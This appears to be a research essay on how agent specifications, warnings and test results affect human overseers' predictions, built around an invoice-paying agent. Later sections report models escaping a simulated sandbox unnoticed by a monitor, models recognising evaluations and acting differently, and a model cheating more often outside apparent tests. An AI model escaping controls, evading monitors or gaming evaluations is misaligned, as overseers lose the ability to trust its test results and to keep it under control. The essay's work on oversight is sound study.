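Wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

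Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were much less cautious, and agreed with about 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. The reasons and links that followed may have outweighed the hedge. Agreement is also a looser measure than reliance, since people can reach the same answer on their own.

A specification can't include this kind of doubt, because its author writes it before any invoice arrives. An agent could express it in a plan or a request for approval if it has a usable estimate of its own chance of error over a whole task. All these experiments, however, concerned single answers to questions.

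### Describing where a system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions closer to the line "ignores credit notes". They recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw short descriptions of the AI's weaknesses, such as that it confused two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

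The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five in one weak spot and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although everyone who used it had read that it was 90% accurate. The descriptions appeared beside the ten items from the weak spots.

People with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds. The two groups did not differ on the satellite images, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. But people with descriptions did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

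The descriptions were meant to help mainly on the items they described, but they clearly did so for only one of the six weak spots. People who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes about woodpeckers, while those who also had the description corrected them. On the hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference in either weak spot. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do with the information. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's verdict on the reviews where it was 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. People may not act on the knowledge that a system usually fails in some situation, even when the arithmetic is simple.

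The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. This is nearly the reverse of the warning-label trial, where the labels changed people's attitudes but barely changed how much the advice influenced them. The researchers couldn't assess how much extra time the descriptions took, because participants took breaks and the timings were too erratic.

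A specification would probably help less than these descriptions, which appeared when people needed them. An overseer has to remember the line "ignores credit notes" from a page read months ago, and drivers in the cruise control research tended to forget limitations they hadn't encountered. Showing that line in the request to approve a payment with a credit note would be closer to what Cabrera and colleagues tested.

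### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two versions of the system.

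Two versions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low. Three other versions delayed the suggestion: one made people choose for themselves first, one made them click a button to see it, and one made them wait 30 seconds. The researchers call these delays "cognitive forcing functions", and they compared the three delaying versions as a group with the two immediate ones.

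| Result for identifying the ingredient | Immediate suggestion | Delayed suggestion | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Delaying the suggestion made people follow wrong advice less often, but it hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that people's accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. People apparently became more willing to reject the AI's advice, including when it was right.

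Delay also made the system seem more complicated. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Delay may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy mental effort, it reduced the rate of following wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance also suffered more in the first group, who trusted and liked the delaying versions significantly less.

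The three ways of delaying the suggestion didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of deciding first. The versions with and without a confidence percentage also didn't differ significantly, which is a reason not to expect too much from stating confidence as a number.

Participants in this experiment decided what the right answer was. An overseer can likewise decide how an invoice should be handled, but discovering false confidence would require them to predict what the agent will do with it. An accounts manager who writes "hold this one for approval" may mean that the agent should hold the invoice, that it will, or both.

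### Explanations in pairs

Another proposal is to give readers a second explanation that corrects the most likely misreading of the first. In the comprehension test described earlier, many people read a counterfactual sentence about glucose and body mass index as if it ranked those measurements by influence. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, suggest pairing such a sentence with a list of how much each measurement contributed to the patient's result. The second explanation should add new information and repeat little of the first, but share enough context for readers to combine the two. It may also be broader or more detailed.

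The paper expresses the amount of new information as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the content of the second explanation and $I(X;Y)$ is its overlap with the first. The symbols come from information theory, but the paper suggests estimating content from things like an explanation's length and the number of features it covers. A high score therefore means that the second explanation adds a lot. It doesn't mean that the addition corrects the mistake readers actually make, so somebody still has to find out what that mistake is.

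Xuan and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet about how the method affects accuracy or reliance, or how much time it takes. They argue reasonably that the obvious alternative, listing everything an explanation omits, would be impractical and would overwhelm readers. For the invoice agent, a pair of lines might be "never changes supplier bank details" and "doesn't check whether a request to change them is genuine". The second line is ten words long and would correct the overseer who expected the agent to flag the suspicious email.

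### What an unmarked case seems to mean

Warning about some cases can make the others look safer. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). For about half the participants, six of the false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. False headlines averaged 0.220 in the group that saw no tags. In the group that saw tags, the tagged headlines averaged 0.187, but the untagged false ones averaged 0.229. True headlines also averaged higher in that group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

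These effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the tags. In a second experiment with 1,568 people, researchers put a large red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked whether people would share each story. The proportion who would consider sharing fell from 29.8% to 16.1% for stamped headlines and rose to 36.2% for unstamped false ones. When the researchers also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE", the proportion for unstamped false headlines fell slightly instead of rising.

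Pennycook and colleagues show that a perfectly rational reader would make the same inference. A simplified version of their argument can be applied to an agent. Let $p$ be the overseer's initial probability that the agent handles some kind of case properly. Let $c$ be the probability that the developer has tested that kind of case, and suppose that the specification lists every failure the tests revealed. If a case isn't on the list, then

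$$P(\text{handles it properly} \mid \text{not listed}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)} .$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$, the probability rises from 50% to 71%. This is correct if the developer tested 60% of the kinds of case. If the true figure is 10%, the probability should be 53%, and the overseer is overconfident by almost 19 points. The overseer's mistake is to overestimate how much the developer tested, and a specification with an impressive list of known failures may encourage it. If the developer also marks the cases that the agent passed, an unmarked case is one that nobody tested, so the probability stays at 50%.

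The trials with AI offer only hints of this effect. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people given descriptions seemed to rely on the AI more for items that had none, though the difference wasn't significant. Relying on it more was right for those items, because the AI was 95% accurate on them. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 85% of unhedged answers when other answers had impersonal hedges, compared with 81% when no answers were hedged. With first-person hedges the figure was about 80%, so those hedges may instead have made people more cautious about the unhedged answers too. The researchers didn't test either difference.

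### When caution costs too much

Warnings can also cause under-reliance, in which people reject or ignore a system that is right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions that the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. An impersonal hedge on a wrong answer raised the share of people who answered correctly from 33% to 48%. On a right answer, it lowered the share from 95% to 83%. If the AI is right with probability $p$, a hedge placed at random therefore changes people's accuracy by about

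$$15.2\,(1-p) - 11.7\,p$$

percentage points. This is positive only if the AI is right less than 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives 74%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, random hedges would reduce accuracy by about 2 points in the first person and 10 points in the impersonal form.

These figures are rough, since people would probably take hedges less seriously if the system were nearly always right. But they suggest that the gains in the main results depended on the AI being wrong half the time. An invoice agent with that error rate would soon be taken out of use. For an agent that handles most invoices correctly, warnings are useful only if they are concentrated on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

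Overseers can also stop noticing a warning that appears on everything. Cabrera and colleagues cite research on this effect, known as alert fatigue, and recommend describing only failures that are common or serious. An accounts manager with 400 invoices to clear may respond to constant warnings by clicking through them or abandoning the agent. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings made people less likely to return to the chatbot. That is a good outcome when the chatbot is sycophantic, but the same reaction to a reliable invoice agent would send the work back to people, who also make mistakes.

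### Which remedies improve predictions?

None of these trials asked people to predict what an agent would do, so they allow only indirect comparisons of general warnings, descriptions of failures, and making people commit to a prediction.

A general warning seems the least likely to improve an overseer's predictions, because it is the same for every invoice and so doesn't indicate which predictions to change. It can help only by lowering confidence or by prompting the overseer to look for more information. In the medical experiment, people could search the web, and even randomly placed hedges improved their answers. An overseer whose only other source is the vendor's product page may not be able to find more information.

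Descriptions of failures could improve predictions directly, because they contain facts about what the system does. An overseer who reads that an agent confuses two suppliers with similar names can predict that mistake without knowing how to prevent it. Cabrera and colleagues measured only whether people corrected the AI, which is harder than predicting its failures, so their mixed results may understate how much such descriptions help with prediction. They also found that trust stayed the same, so the descriptions probably did not work by lowering confidence overall. But a description can improve predictions only about failures that somebody has found.

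Making people commit to a prediction gives them no new facts and may not make them less confident. In the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, answering questions about what the model would predict didn't significantly lower people's ratings of their own understanding. Seeing their scores did lower those ratings, at least among the crowd workers. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people found more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier work had done, though their confidence barely changed. Feedback therefore seems to matter more than predicting. An accounts department could provide it with little effort by having the overseer write down what the agent will do with twenty varied invoices, then running those invoices through the agent in a test account.

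The experiment that would settle the question about specifications would require overseers to make explicit predictions, which most overseers never do at work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that asking people to predict a system's output may itself force them to pay attention to it. Overseers in the experiment might therefore read the specification more carefully than usual, so the experiment could underestimate how much false confidence specifications cause in an ordinary office.

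## Specification formats that show what is enforced, tested or unknown

A developer who wants overseers to predict an agent better can start by rewriting its specification. The three lines used so far for the invoice agent don't show whether software backs up each limit, what anybody has tested, or which version of the agent they describe. With invented software details and test results, a fuller text could look like this:

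| Status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tested | Reads PDF invoices from the accounts inbox and instructs the bank to pay them on the due date. Paid the wrong amount for 6 of 300 invoices picked at random from last year's. |
| Known failure | Ignores credit notes and pays the full amount. This caused all six errors. |
| Enforced | Can't send a transfer of 5,000 euros or more until a person approves it. Doesn't add up separate invoices for the same job. |
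| Enforced | Can pay only into the account stored in the supplier's record, and can't change that account. Doesn't check whether a request to change it is genuine. |
| Instructed | Told not to create supplier records, but able to. Created none in 20 tests that tempted it to, so the true rate could be as high as 14%. |
| Untested | Duplicate invoices, foreign currencies and anything else not listed here. |
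| Valid for | Version 2.3. The vendor ran the tests on 3 November 2026, and nobody else has repeated them. Out of date if the vendor changes the model, instructions or tools, if a new kind of invoice starts arriving, or after 3 February 2027. |

The status labels are meant to keep readers from mistaking a disclosure for a promise. "Never changes supplier bank details" could have meant an intention, a technical barrier or a test result. The new text has one row for the barrier that protects stored account details and another for new supplier records, which are covered only by an instruction, so an overseer can see that a fraudster's best chance is to use a new record.

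Other changes replace terms that could be misread. "Schedules payments" could have meant proposing a date, so it now reads "instructs the bank to pay". "Payment" became "transfer" because the old term left it unclear whether two invoices of 4,900 euros for one job need approval. The new term makes clear that they don't. The company may dislike that, but it can now find out before such invoices arrive.

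The "untested" row gives every unlisted case a status, because some readers assume that a text is complete. Some overseers will probably guess anyway, as many people did in the comprehension test on glucose and body mass index. The last row shows who ran the tests, because readers might assume that the tester was independent.

An author can say which statements are enforced or tested only if they know. Most developers in the Agent Index had published no results from internal safety tests, so a business that builds on another company's platform might have to list half its statements as "untested". The specification would at least show overseers how little is known about the agent.

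Vendors also have a commercial reason to avoid such a text, because a rival's three confident lines will look better beside it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) analyses this problem for agents that pick other agents from public listings. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's argument that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Listings under MCP and A2A state that an agent has a skill, but have no fields for how reliably it performs, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. A careful developer therefore gains no advantage in these listings, because a careless one can publish an identical entry.

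Mittal proposes a more detailed listing. For an agent that summarises legal clauses, it might give a reliability of 0.91, the name, size and date of the test behind that number, the document length beyond which accuracy falls, the software version, and an expiry date 30 days away. A change of version would invalidate the earlier evidence. The size of the test strongly affects how precise the reliability figure is. If the 0.91 comes from 100 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.84 and 0.95, while 1,000 cases would narrow that to between 0.89 and 0.93.

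Mittal puts the most weight on evidence that others can reproduce, since anyone can make up a number. An outside tester would publish a record of tests that others could rerun, and a caller could also set an agent a task with a known answer. Vendors then have a reason to be honest if faking a good record costs more than they would gain by exaggerating. Mittal concedes that a tester and a vendor could still collude, and that some abilities are expensive to retest. Mittal argues from economic theory and reports no new experiment.

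### How to state a failure rate

Without the figure of 14%, "none in 20 tests" would look like a perfect record. Suppose that the agent creates an unwanted supplier record with probability $p$ whenever a case tempts it to. If the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

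The bound is about 14% for 20 tests and 1% for 300. It is approximately $3/n$ for $n$ tests, so the vendor would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%.

An agent with a true failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. The chance that the true rate is below the bound also depends on how reliable such agents usually are, so it is not necessarily 95%. When tests find failures, the same reasoning gives a bound above the observed rate. For 6 errors in 300 invoices, the observed rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 4%.

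A rate also needs a clear denominator. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes tests in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The 45% is useful for judging the monitor, but anyone estimating how often the model escapes unnoticed when told to try needs the 16%.

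Failure rates for single steps can also look better than failure rates for whole tasks. Mittal gives the example of three agents in a chain, each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the final result is right about 61% of the time. An overseer of the invoice agent needs the failure rate per invoice, since the invoice is what the company pays.

### Why the bound may not hold in use

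The formula holds only if the tests resemble the work. The vendor tested the agent on last year's invoices, which were all in euros. Suppose the company starts buying from Polish suppliers, and one invoice in twenty now arrives in złoty. If the agent reads those amounts as euros, it gets at least 5% of invoices wrong, although the vendor's tests put the upper bound at 4%.

OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* describes a similar bias in safety tests. Developers usually design these tests for particular kinds of misbehaviour and favour situations where it has happened before, so the results may be a poor guide to how often it happens across all uses. Tests can also be less independent than they look, since 300 invoices on the same supplier's template are closer to one test than to 300.

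A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

cheema distinguishes between a model considering that it might be in a test and acting on that possibility, and uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not a model thinks it is in a test. The 43% from Anthropic's audit of the same model refers to acting on the possibility, and the equivalent figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. AISI and Anthropic used different tests, so subtracting 43 from 96 wouldn't show how often the model's suspicion didn't affect its behavior.

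Overseers also cannot safely assume that models behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its behaviour, with correct and false descriptions having opposite effects.

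One small experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

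A gap of that size would make the bound useless. An agent that fails 7% of the time when it recognises a test has a 23% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Its vendor could then truthfully report an upper bound of 14%, even though the agent fails in 34% of real cases. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the error can also go in the other direction, so an overseer can't correct for test recognition by adding a safety margin.

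Making tests more like real work should help with both problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents a method from OpenAI in which models suspect a test about as often as they do in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the new frequency better than figures from earlier real use did in 8 of 11 comparisons. It also predicted better than deliberately difficult prompts did in all four comparisons. An accounts department could do something similar by running last month's real emails and invoices through the agent in a test account. A specification should therefore give the source of the test cases as well as their number.

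### Probing the edges of a declared scope

Random invoices rarely fall close to the edge of an agent's scope, so somebody has to write cases that do. AgentTrust, the software Red Hat released in August 2026, automates this by reading an agent card and generating requests inside the declared scope, just outside it, and clearly outside it. For the weather agent described earlier, a request to schedule a meeting is clearly outside the scope. For the invoice agent, a request to raise somebody's salary might be clearly outside, while a pro forma invoice, which looks like a bill but doesn't ask for payment, might be just outside.

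A language model grades each answer from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called, which can reveal problems that the answer hides. For example, an agent might decline a request outside its scope, but only after calling a tool that its card doesn't mention. Or it might answer a question about the weather in Tokyo by describing the city's climate from memory instead of looking up the weather. Either problem reduces the score for that answer to zero, and a single call to an undeclared tool also reduces the agent's overall score to zero. Using a declared tool for a request outside the scope halves the score for that answer.

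Red Hat's own example shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a violation. The weather agent's card describes a skill covering "current weather conditions" but also has the tag "forecast". A question about tomorrow's rain fits the tag but not the description. Whatever the grading model decides, an overseer could reasonably have predicted the opposite. Correcting the card may be the most useful response in such a case.

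Red Hat acknowledges other limits. The grading model may miss the same problems the agent misses. The software handles only single exchanges, whereas an invoice agent may need a dozen steps. Normal behaviour is hard to establish for an agent with many rarely used tools. Near misses are deliberately difficult, so the share an agent fails isn't its failure rate in ordinary work. Red Hat explains how AgentTrust examines agents but gives no evidence that overseers who see its results make better predictions.

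### When the agent must hand back control

Even a clear limit doesn't settle whether an agent that reaches it will stop, ask somebody, or look for a way around it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, suggest settling this before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. The same person then inspects what happened and revises the text.

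Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Having the leader approve every message would defeat the agent's purpose. Periodically reviewing overall patterns would not be enough to protect unpublished work that a colleague had shared in confidence. A rule that the agent must stop whenever a journalist asks about unpublished work would bring the leader in at the right moment.

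The invoice agent's specification could include two such conditions:

- Stops and asks if the account number on an invoice differs from the stored one.
- Stops and asks if an email looks suspicious.

The conditions about account numbers and suspicious emails look equally firm, but a developer can enforce the first because software can compare two account numbers. The second is an instructed limit because it depends on the agent noticing that an email is suspicious, so it needs a test result showing how many suspicious emails the agent missed. The text should also explain what happens if the agent hands a decision back and nobody replies. Waiting until Monday may incur a late fee, but if the agent pays on Friday evening anyway, it has made the decision it was supposed to hand back.

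In their philosophical account, Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. With the account-number condition, the accounts department might forget about recently merged suppliers (specification), or a programmer might compare only the last four digits (translation). An agent merely told to stop might pay anyway (compliance), and perhaps nobody reads the log (inspection). An overseer who sees only the sentence in the specification can't tell whether any of these has happened. Baum and colleagues also discuss the objection that setting rules in advance may create an illusion of control.

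Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a similar condition for individual decisions. Whenever an agent makes an important choice, its record should include a "falsifier", meaning whatever would have changed its recommendation. The record also gives the options, the recommendation, the reasons and the degree of confidence. The invoice agent might record that it could pay or hold an invoice, and that it paid because the invoice matched a purchase order. It might add that it was only fairly confident because the scan was blurred, and that it would have held the invoice if the delivery note had listed fewer boxes.

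An agent can write a plausible falsifier that has nothing to do with how it decides. Lumbroso therefore suggests a test:

1. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the record, and predicts whether a particular change would alter the decision.
2. The same model receives the original task again without the record, once unchanged and once with the change.
3. The tester compares the prediction with what the model does.

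For the invoice, the tester could supply a delivery note that shows two boxes missing. If the model still pays, the falsifier may not describe something that would change its decision, although the model may also behave inconsistently or lack some context from the original run. The tester should also make a change that ought not to matter, such as putting a new logo on the invoice. If the model pays with one logo and withholds payment with another, something that isn't in the record is affecting its decision.

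This test comes close to measuring how a text affects an overseer's predictions. It would measure false confidence directly if the reader also gave a probability for each prediction. Lumbroso reports no results from the test. The paper describes three of Lumbroso's own projects, which it explicitly presents as illustrations, without a comparison. It also describes a public software project where a collaborator checked the stated reason for a proposed change, found that it was wrong, and got the recommendation withdrawn. This case shows how a recorded reason can help someone catch a mistake, but not how often that happens. Lumbroso also warns that any such format becomes ceremony once people fill in the fields and nobody checks them.

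### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will soon require more than a three-line specification for high-risk AI systems. Article 13, in the text adopted in 2024, requires providers to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create serious risks, and human oversight arrangements. They must also cover changes the provider has planned in advance, the system's expected lifetime and its maintenance.

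Much of the rewritten specification would fit under these headings, including the test results, the known failure and parts of the last row. But Article 13 doesn't require providers to separate enforced limits from instructed ones, or to list what they haven't tested. A provider could probably comply and still write "never changes supplier bank details".

These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the section containing Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date for high-risk systems built into products as 2 August 2028. The amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU)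 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Even then, many agents will fall outside these rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that only pays suppliers' invoices probably wouldn't. The invoice agent's overseer would have to ask for the information, perhaps as a condition of the purchase.

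### Will anybody read it?

The rewritten specification has about 180 words, compared with 27 for the original. An overseer can read it in about a minute, but one with a dozen agents and a new text every three months may well stop reading them. A table of test results could then falsely reassure the overseer, much as many people assume that a privacy policy protects them without opening it.

One answer is a layered text, which opens with a few lines and puts the details underneath for anyone who needs them. The choice of opening lines matters a great deal. Lumbroso describes the forms that judges in Virginia used when sentencing nonviolent offenders. A ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to prison, but the risk score behind it was in the worksheets that followed. This layout made it easy for judges to follow or ignore the recommendation without looking further, though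 nobody has shown that they would have decided differently with the score on the cover.

A vendor who chooses the opening lines will be tempted to fill them with what the agent can do. For an overseer, the surprising parts are more useful:

> The agent pays invoices under 5,000 euros without asking. It ignores credit notes and doesn't check whether a request to change bank details is genuine. It hasn't been tested on duplicates or foreign currencies.

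This version also has 27 words, but it should prevent several of the wrong predictions that the original text could cause, so the choice of facts may matter more than length. It leaves out the agent's purpose and enforced limits, but an overseer who has just bought an invoice agent knows its purpose, and the details are one click away.

People seem to like short summaries. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners labels for AI models that resembled the EU's energy labels for household appliances. The interviewees liked the simplicity, but some misunderstood parts of the labels. Fischer and colleagues suggest interactive labels that each reader can adapt, which is close to a layered text. One interviewee praised the label for helping them "to land on a decision immediately", which could be a problem for an overseer. Another found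 it very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". Eleven of the 16 rated themselves as AI engineers or experts. The interviews recorded participants' opinions and did not measure how well they could predict a model's behaviour.

Fischer and colleagues' proposal is therefore the only one of these with evidence from prospective readers. Red Hat examined agents, Mittal reasons from economics, Baum and colleagues from philosophy, and Lumbroso from examples. Their ideas may be good, but they don't establish that a better text will help an overseer make better predictions.

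A short prediction quiz before approval would check this for each overseer. After reading the specification, the overseer would predict what the agent does in a few awkward cases and state how confident they are. For the invoice agent, the questions could be:

| Case | Right answer |
|---|---|
| A supplier bills 9,800 euros as two invoices of 4,900. | Pays both without asking |
| A regular supplier emails to ask for payment into a new account. | Pays into the old account and flags nothing |
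| A credit note for 200 euros comes with an invoice. | Pays the full amount |
| The same invoice arrives twice. | The specification doesn't settle this |

The vendor should confirm the first three answers by running the agent, since a quiz based only on the text would test reading comprehension and repeat any mistakes it contains. The overseer should see the right answers immediately, because feedback seemed to matter more than predicting in the trials described earlier.

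Four questions are too few to measure one person's false confidence. Colleagues may also share the answers, and a quiz that people can retake until they pass soon becomes a formality. The quiz may be more useful to the vendor than to any single overseer. If 60 of 100 overseers expect the agent to flag the email about a new account, the vendor has found a line in the specification that needs rewriting.
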